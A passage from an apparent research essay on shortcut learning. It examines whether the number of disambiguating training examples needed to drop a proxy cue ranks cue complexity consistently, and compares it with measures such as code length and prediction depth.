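A standard method would give a general ranking only if other methods put the cues in the same order, and they don't always. Under ordinary training, Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests both needed about 10 percent distinguishing levels, but their thresholds were very different under ACCEL with estimated regret. With that method, 1 percent was enough in Cheese in the Corner, but in Keys and Chests the mouse did worse than under ordinary training.

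The timing of the disambiguating examples may matter too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) proposes that a network relies more on a cue that predicted the label reliably early in training. It distinguishes this reliability from image quality, since a degraded image can still contain a cue that predicts the label well. If the hypothesis is right, 100 disambiguating examples would move the network further off the proxy at the start of training than at the end. Brown and Young's results are consistent with this, since their agents were still attracted to features of their first goal after training on a second.

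### Tests for a valid measure

The dose can measure complexity, even for one learner and one training method, only if it ranks cues in the same order whatever they compete with. If title case requires a higher dose than sentence length when the intended cue is an irregular verb, it should also require a higher dose when the intended cue is an adjective. MSGS is well suited to checking this because it pairs each of its five proxies with the same four grammatical features.

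Title case and sentence length seem fairly stable at the two ends of the order that Warstadt and colleagues found. But they report considerable variation between specific pairs, and they plot individual runs instead of giving a threshold for each pair. With only four doses, many pairs would have the same measured threshold anyway. The results therefore can't show whether the order of the cues between those two ends holds for every grammatical feature.

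Repeating the grid with ten doses and ten seeds would take 2,000 fine-tuning runs for one model.

Code lengths gave mixed results on the same test. GPT-2's code length for a "-" at the start of a prompt was about the same whether the "-" was the proxy (171 bits) or the intended cue (159 bits). But BERT's code length for the filler-gap rule nearly doubled when the proxy changed.

Thresholds should also be consistent across seeds and dataset sizes after conversion to bits. If a real network needed 100 disambiguating examples in training sets of 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the conversion would give gaps of 573, 808 and 1,141 bits, so it would be wrong for that network.

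The image classifiers come closest to passing. When Marty and colleagues changed the share of images in which color was misleading, the dataset size at which the networks switched cues changed roughly as their formula predicted. This is expected if the gap between color and shape stays about the same in bits. But they trained few networks at each of the larger dataset sizes, and the shares were much larger than most doses in the language experiments.

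The dose must also agree with a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on learning speed. One candidate is *prediction depth*, roughly the layer at which a network reaches its final answer for an example. *Beyond Distribution Shift* uses this measure and finds that harmful proxies tend to have a low depth. Another candidate, used by Zhou and Landsittel (2026) in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, is the amount by which a network's fitted outputs change when the labels change slightly. A third is how easily a linear classifier can detect a feature before training. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks usually preferred the more easily detected of two equally predictive image features.

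| Measure | What it depends on | How researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed program length | Size of a strategy's code and data after file compression | Wurgaft and colleagues predicted switches between strategies, after fitting three constants |
| Local learning coefficient | How many nearby weight settings work almost equally well | Elliott and colleagues compared the corner and cheese policies |
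| Prediction depth | Layer at which the network settles on its answer | *Beyond Distribution Shift* detects harmful proxies |
| Degrees of freedom | Change in outputs when labels change | Zhou and Landsittel measured whole networks, not competing cues |
| Decodability before training | How well a linear classifier detects the cue in an untrained network | Predicted the preferred cue in earlier work described by Hermann and colleagues |

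There is some reason to expect agreement. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes research in which even networks with random weights tended to compute simple functions, as measured by Fourier frequency (how rapidly the output varies with the input), polynomial order and compressibility. Because these networks were untrained, learning speed can't explain the result, and at least part of the bias toward simplicity must come from the network's design.

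But the measures may not agree. Zhou and Landsittel compared three and found that they gave similar results only when the fitted network adequately represented the process that generated the data. A network that follows a proxy may not meet that condition. Nobody appears to have compared several of these measures as predictors of which cue a network will choose, or compared any of them with a full series of doses.

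The number-sequence experiments give partial evidence that the dose does not measure a cue's program length. The rules "contains a 1" and "the first number equals the last" are nearly equal in written length, but their doses differed clearly because the second rule was much harder for the LSTM to learn.
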